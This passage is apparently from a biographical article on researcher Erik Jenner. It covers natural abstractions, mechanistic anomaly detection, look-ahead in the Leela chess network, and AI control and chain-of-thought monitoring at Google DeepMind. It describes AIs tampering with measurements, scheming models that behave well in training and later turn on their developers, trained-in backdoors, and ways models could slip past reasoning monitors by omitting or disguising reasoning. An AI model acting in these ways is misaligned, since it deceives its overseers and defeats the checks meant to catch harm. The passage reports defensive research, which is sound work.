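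The nine claims fall under two hypotheses, apart from a background assumption that the universe permits good summaries at all. Under the universality hypothesis, many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, these form a roughly discrete set, and a general intelligence can learn any of them. Without discreteness, a mind could in principle blend concepts freely, for example by tracking only a weighted sum of a gear's rotation speed and temperature. The redundant information hypothesis is a mathematical proposal that natural abstractions depend only on information that many parts of a system share. Any small patch of the gear reveals how fast the whole gear turns, but the velocity of a single atom does not help predict a distant patch.

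If universality holds, meaning that AI systems form the same concepts as people, researchers have a good chance of recognising those concepts inside a network. In an especially lucky case, the network would already represent human values, and alignment would mainly mean getting the AI to pursue them.

#### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's best-known result, the Telephone Theorem, is named after the children's game in which a message passes down a line in whispers. If each person hears only the previous one, nobody can know more about the original message than the person before them. If X₀ is the message and Xₙ is what the nth person hears, the mutual information I(X₀; Xₙ) cannot increase as n grows. It also cannot fall below zero, so it must level off.

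Once the information about the original message has levelled off, almost none is lost from one person to the next, so whatever still helps in guessing the message must be passing along the line almost unchanged. More precisely, one can compute a summary of each Xₙ that contains everything Xₙ reveals about X₀, and these summaries converge as n goes to infinity. Wentworth concluded that, in the long run, information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. He hoped that this would make abstractions easier to find, because a program could search for conserved quantities without computing with enormous probability distributions.

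#### What the theorems leave open

Jenner and colleagues thought that the universe probably allows good summaries, but that the theorems gave little reason to believe most of the key claims. None of the results implied that different minds learn the same abstractions, or that these abstractions are discrete or small. Wentworth had called it "basically proven" that a summary much smaller than the system usually captures the information relevant far away, although his theorems did not address the summary's size. In his response to the review, he accepted this criticism and said he had been overexcited.

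He also agreed with their complaint about infinite limits. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing beside it but is lost in noise at the distance of another galaxy. Most useful concepts are like this, so a theorem about infinitely long chains is of little use for understanding them. Wentworth replied that he had been working on finite versions for months, and later admitted that they were harder than he expected.

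Another gap concerns the form in which a mind stores information. A well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Two minds could likewise hold the same information but have no practical way to translate between their concepts. Wentworth fully agreed and said this had become his main topic.

Jenner and Wentworth disagreed about how to divide the world into parts. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, each particle's position reveals something about the other's, so the system contains redundant information. That redundancy can disappear if the same system is described by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Wentworth answered that physical influences are local, which makes some ways of dividing the world much more natural than others. Jenner was not convinced, since physicists routinely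 describe large numbers of particles by their centre of mass, which depends on all of them at once. His example shows that Wentworth needed, but had not supplied, a stricter notion of a reasonable description than the one physicists use.

Wentworth and David Lorell took up several of these problems in *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents who make the same predictions about their observations but explain them with different hidden variables, and give conditions under which one agent's variable must be a function of the other's. Roughly, the variable has to account for all the dependence between the parts of the system, and separate parts have to reveal its value. The results allow for small errors, so they do not need an infinite limit, and they bear directly on when two minds' concepts match. They still assume that the system is already divided into parts, and the function may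 be very hard to compute even when it exists.

#### Usefulness and method

The three reviewers agreed with Wentworth that abstraction matters for alignment. They doubted that a general theory would quickly yield good definitions of concepts such as "agency", as he hoped. They considered such concepts closer to mathematics than to trees or gears. They also doubted that a theory of abstraction had to come first. Probability theory rests on measure theory, but one can do a lot of useful probability without it. Wentworth thought success more likely than the reviewers did, but granted that he could not yet show others why.

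They argued that interpretability researchers were already working out what a network's internal signals mean, often by tracing how the network computes them from inputs that people understand. Wentworth replied that this had worked only for small, simple circuits such as edge detectors. He added that if understanding the inputs and the circuit were enough, there would be no problem left to solve, since a neural network is itself a circuit. Jenner agreed that existing methods broke down on larger circuits.

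The reviewers criticized Wentworth's method more bluntly. He considered his hypothesis empirical, yet almost two years after he announced a project to test it, there had been no major experiments. He engaged little with existing research on whether networks learn the same features, where the evidence was mixed. He also left many claims imprecise, hoping a mathematician would make them precise later, but for a year and a half nobody did. This imprecision led to at least one error. Wentworth told the reviewers that his proof of a result he had hoped for was wrong, and that he now thought the result itself was 80% likely to be false.

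Wentworth defended his style as a way to reach the truth quickly. He argued that formalising an idea too early can fix it in the wrong form, and that academics often add rigour to protect themselves from criticism. He had run some simple experiments on networks trained on handwritten digits, and he cared more about what he learned from them than about whether they would persuade others. Jenner sympathised, and admitted that he had put things in his own papers purely to make them defensible. But he thought that more precision would have helped Wentworth reach true results faster. The failed proof and Wentworth's admission about the finite case support Jenner's view.

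Jenner later stood by the review's criticisms but was unsure it had had much impact, because people were by then discussing natural abstractions much less. He also wished he had made clearer how much more optimistic Wentworth's writing was than his own view.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In the 2023 agenda, Jenner had said he might end up with something like mechanistic anomaly detection, an idea from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI predicts what the security cameras will show over the next hour. It may predict that they will show the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The AI presumably arrives at the same prediction differently in each case.

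By April 2024 Jenner was working on mechanistic anomaly detection himself. That month, *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) explained the problem to newcomers and emphasized its similarity to interpretability more than ARC had. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, which he wrote with Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels, proposed experiments.

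The task starts with a model and a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal. The detector must decide, for each new input, whether the model is producing its output in the usual way. It may have access to examples of new inputs in advance, but not to labels showing which are anomalous. With those labels, this would be an ordinary classification problem.

A simple detector records the model's internal activations on the trusted inputs and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a new input with activations a, it calculates

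(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

which is large if the activations lie far from the mean in directions where they normally vary little. Above some threshold, it raises an alarm. Nobody has to understand what the activations mean. The weakness is that an input can be unusual for harmless reasons, such as an unfamiliar topic, and a distance of this kind does not distinguish a new subject from a new mechanism.

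Abstractions offer a more principled test. Suppose a simplified model matches the network's internal steps on all the trusted inputs, so that the condition f(τ(m)) = τ′(f(m)) holds at least approximately. If the match fails on a new input, the network is no longer working the way the abstraction describes. A related proposal is to search for any explanation that fits the trusted data but fails on the new input, and to raise an alarm if one exists. Jenner and colleagues considered abstractions less general than the heuristic arguments ARC hoped to use to define a "reason", but practical to try on large models right away.

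They especially wanted to catch two kinds of failure. In one, an AI tampers with measurements, as with the cameras. In the other, an AI behaves well during training only because that serves its purposes, and turns on its developers once it believes it can win. That belief would not affect its behaviour on the trusted inputs, so its appearance should count as an anomaly.

No one can safely collect examples of an AI takeover, so the experiments use substitutes. A common one is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that researchers train into a model to make it misbehave, and the detector has to recognise inputs that contain it. This gives a clear score, which interpretability research often lacks, and lets researchers borrow methods from computer security. But a model with a backdoor has already misbehaved in training, whereas a scheming model might misbehave for the first time when it could do serious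 harm. Jenner and his co-authors acknowledged that their benchmarks might all be poor substitutes for the real danger, and suggested using many different ones and deliberately attacking the detectors. In later tests on language models, some detectors did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

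## Look-ahead in a chess network and the move to Google DeepMind, 2024 to 2026

While working on anomaly detection, Jenner also led a study of how one neural network chooses chess moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network works out later moves before choosing the current one, or relies purely on rules of thumb. One such rule is that a knight is often well placed where it attacks two pieces at once. A player can spot such a square from where the pieces stand, without thinking about any later move.

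Both answers were plausible. Human players and hand-written chess programs look ahead, but earlier research suggested that networks of this type tend to add up the results of many shallow computations, which fits rules of thumb better. Other researchers had found reasoning algorithms inside networks, but mostly in small ones trained for the purpose on simple artificial tasks. Jenner and his co-authors wanted an example from a network built to perform well. They chose chess partly because programmers know how to write look-ahead by hand, and so know what to search for. They also thought that networks that learn to optimise internally might pose new risks, and that a chess network could be a harmless place to study them.

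Shreyas Kapur of Berkeley built the software for the experiments and contributed ideas. Vasil Georgiev, an independent researcher, made one of the central discoveries. Cameron Allen and Scott Emmons, also at Berkeley, gave regular feedback, and Russell advised the project. Emmons had already worked with Jenner on *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

### The network and the puzzles

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search program that uses these suggestions to explore many possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network without the search program. This network takes in one position and gives a probability for every legal move, so any look-ahead has to happen inside it, in a single pass. A bot that plays with a slightly smaller Leela policy network has reached ratings above 2600 on the website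 Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. A language model keeps a list of numbers, its activations, for each word or part of a word. Leela keeps one for each of the 64 squares and updates all of them at every layer. At the end, it computes a move's score from two of these lists, those for the square the piece leaves and the target square, where it lands. Jenner and his co-authors guessed that the middle layers similarly store future moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

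They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a record of the best play that follows. To remove puzzles that simple heuristics might solve, they used a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters and discarded any puzzle in which it gave one of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%. They kept only puzzles that the large network solved, because otherwise they would not know which future moves to look for. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

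In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 to give checkmate. They count each player's turn as one move, so White gives up the knight for the sake of the third move. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's move should be present on h4 before the network has chosen the knight's move.

### Changing one square at a time

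Activation patching tests whether such information matters. Researchers run the network on the original position and on a slightly altered one. They then repeat the original run, but at one layer they replace a single square's activations with those from the altered run and let the remaining layers continue as usual. If the correct move becomes much less likely, the square's original activations held information the network needed.

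Patching would reveal little about look-ahead if the alteration spoiled the winning move for an obvious reason, such as a new enemy pawn guarding the knight's target square. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated a few hundred small changes to each position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They looked for changes that made the large network abandon the winning move but hardly affected the weak network, then used the one with the least effect on the weak network.

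In the example, the altered square was h6. In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected, since the two inputs differ only there. The most important square was h4 in the middle layers and g6, where the knight lands, in the late layers.

This pattern held across the dataset. The researchers measured each effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves left 61 squares, and patching the one with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

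The target square of the second move, the opponent's reply, was not comparably important. Jenner and his co-authors did not know why, but they suggested that the reply might be too obvious in these puzzles to matter much, or that hiding the opponent's best reply might not make the first move look worse.

### Attention heads

If the network uses the third move to choose the first, information has to travel between the squares of those two moves. Transformers move information with attention heads. Each of Leela's 360 heads computes a 64 × 64 table of weights, which determine how much information each square receives from every other square.

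Georgiev noticed one head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), and conjectured that it carries information from the third move's target square back to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). The team tested this by setting the single weight for that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights that the network computes for each position. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

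However, the result depends on the kind of puzzle. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. In the rest, most effects were weaker, and removing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing the one expected to matter. L12H12 therefore can't be the general mechanism of look-ahead in this network.

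Jenner and colleagues also looked for heads that compute the consequences of the third move. They found 78 whose weights resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They tested these heads only on puzzles that continue after the third move. For each puzzle, they took the heads matching the piece that makes the third move and blocked information from leaving its target square, except to the square the piece comes from, so that the network could still represent the move itself. In the example, this should stop the network from computing what a rook on h4 would attack. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

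### Reading the third move

The team then tried to read the third move directly from the activations, using a probe, a small model that predicts some fact from a network's internal state. Their probe gives every square y the score

h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h₁,

where h_y is the list of activations on y, h₁ is the list on the first move's target square, and U and V are matrices learned from 70% of the puzzles. The square with the highest score is the predicted target of the third move. This copies the form in which an attention head compares two squares. A second probe of the same kind then finds the square the piece comes from.

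On the remaining puzzles, the probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy using activations from layer 12. Probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights predicted the target square only 15% of the time, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. The patching experiments indicate that the network uses this information, which a probe alone cannot show.

Jenner announced the study on the Alignment Forum, writing that he considered it "clear evidence of learned look-ahead", and it appeared at NeurIPS later that year. The paper lists several limits. It does not describe the algorithm that Leela uses, and it examines a single line of play, so it does not show whether the network compares several lines, as a full search would. It covers only difficult tactical positions. Chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly, and the results support no immediate conclusions about language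 models.

### Longer lines and wrong answers

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer puzzles. Cruz found that the fifth move's square mattered in most types of five-move puzzle, as the third move's square had in the original study. Probes could still find the seventh move, the player's fourth turn, better than chance but not reliably, and this seemed close to the network's limit.

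Cruz also examined whether the network compares lines. In 609 positions, the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. This is consistent with the network comparing the two lines, which the original study had not claimed.

The mechanisms were quite specialised, however. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which of the three moves land on the same square. The head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move went elsewhere, especially if checkmate followed. Another head was more active in positions without a checkmate. When all three moves, or only the first two, went to different squares, no single head stood out. Cruz concluded that the experiments could not settle whether the network plans or uses sophisticated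 pattern matching. But the same head responds to the same pattern later in a line, which is hard to explain if the network has only memorised particular opening moves of a combination.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network, BT4, with a different method that breaks its computations into thousands of simpler features. One of their examples also showed look-ahead, so it is probably not unique to the network Jenner studied. In another position, the network gave an immediate checkmate with the queen a probability of only 28.8%, less than it gave a pawn capture. When they suppressed a feature that registers one of White's own pawns near the king, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6%.

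Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many such failures in Jenner's original network. They fed the activations from each layer into the network's output stage to see which move it would have chosen at that point. In some puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move, but the network finally chose a different one. They called these forgotten puzzles, and found 8,648 that otherwise met almost the same criteria as the puzzles in the 2024 study.

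Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three of the original tests and found that look-ahead still worked in these positions. The third move's target square was again unusually important, the single weight in L12H12 again had a large effect in over 10% of puzzles, and probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The late layers seemed to favour safe play so strongly that they overrode the correct answer.

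To test this, they shifted the activations near the end of the network so that it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation, but with the same change the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in a general collection that had not been solved at any layer. The change may therefore work partly by making the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice. Across the general collection, the changed network solved 519 additional puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before.

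These results strengthen the claim that Leela looks ahead, since the evidence reappears in thousands of positions that the original study excluded. Jenner and colleagues had kept only puzzles that the network solved, which selected for cases where look-ahead agreed with the final move. The new results show that in other positions, predicting Leela's move from the look-ahead mechanism alone would give the wrong answer.

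### Google DeepMind

Jenner joined Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team as a research scientist in February 2025. The team is the company's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. According to his MATS page, he focuses on AI control, which seeks to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have bad goals, and he has worked with over a dozen mentees through MATS, CHAI internships and other programmes. Emmons also worked at Google DeepMind as a research scientist but has since become independent, according to MATS's *Scott Emmons*.

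Several of Jenner's publications on dblp from late 2024 and 2025 test whether language models can evade the monitors meant to catch their misbehaviour. In July 2025, he and 40 co-authors from most of the leading AI companies and several research groups published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on monitoring AI models by reading their reasoning. The paper calls the readable reasoning of current models a new but fragile opportunity for safety.

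Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An automated monitor can read this text and flag signs of bad intentions, which are sometimes as plain as "Let's hack". The paper gives two reasons this can work. Models often reason in writing even when they don't have to, and on hard enough tasks they have to. Within a single pass, a transformer's information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a result from a late layer in further work, the model has to write it down and read it back. A long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text.

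Leela looks ahead within its 15 layers without producing any written reasoning, so a network can evidently do some planning that no one could monitor by reading text. The position paper's argument covers only tasks that require more steps than a single pass through the network allows, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that some dangerous actions may not require much reasoning. Even when a model must write out its reasoning, it might omit the incriminating part or learn to disguise it.

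They called the opportunity fragile because ordinary changes in training could destroy it. If developers reward a model only for correct results, its reasoning may drift away from readable English. If they train the reasoning itself to look harmless, it may no longer reflect how the model reaches its decisions. New architectures might let models reason at length without writing anything. The paper recommends that developers measure how well they can monitor each model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and deploy it. It does not recommend preserving readable reasoning in every case, since training the reasoning directly might sometimes make a model much safer.

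A year later, in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, the team's leaders wrote that their team's work had helped change the prevailing view that chains of thought were too unfaithful to be useful (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). This is their own impression, and the position paper has too many authors to tell how much Jenner contributed to that influence.

They also wrote that they expect to rely more on AI control if models stop reasoning in readable text. On 18 June 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) had published its AI Control Roadmap, a plan for internal safeguards meant to catch AI agents working against the company. Jenner was one of the roadmap's seven research authors.
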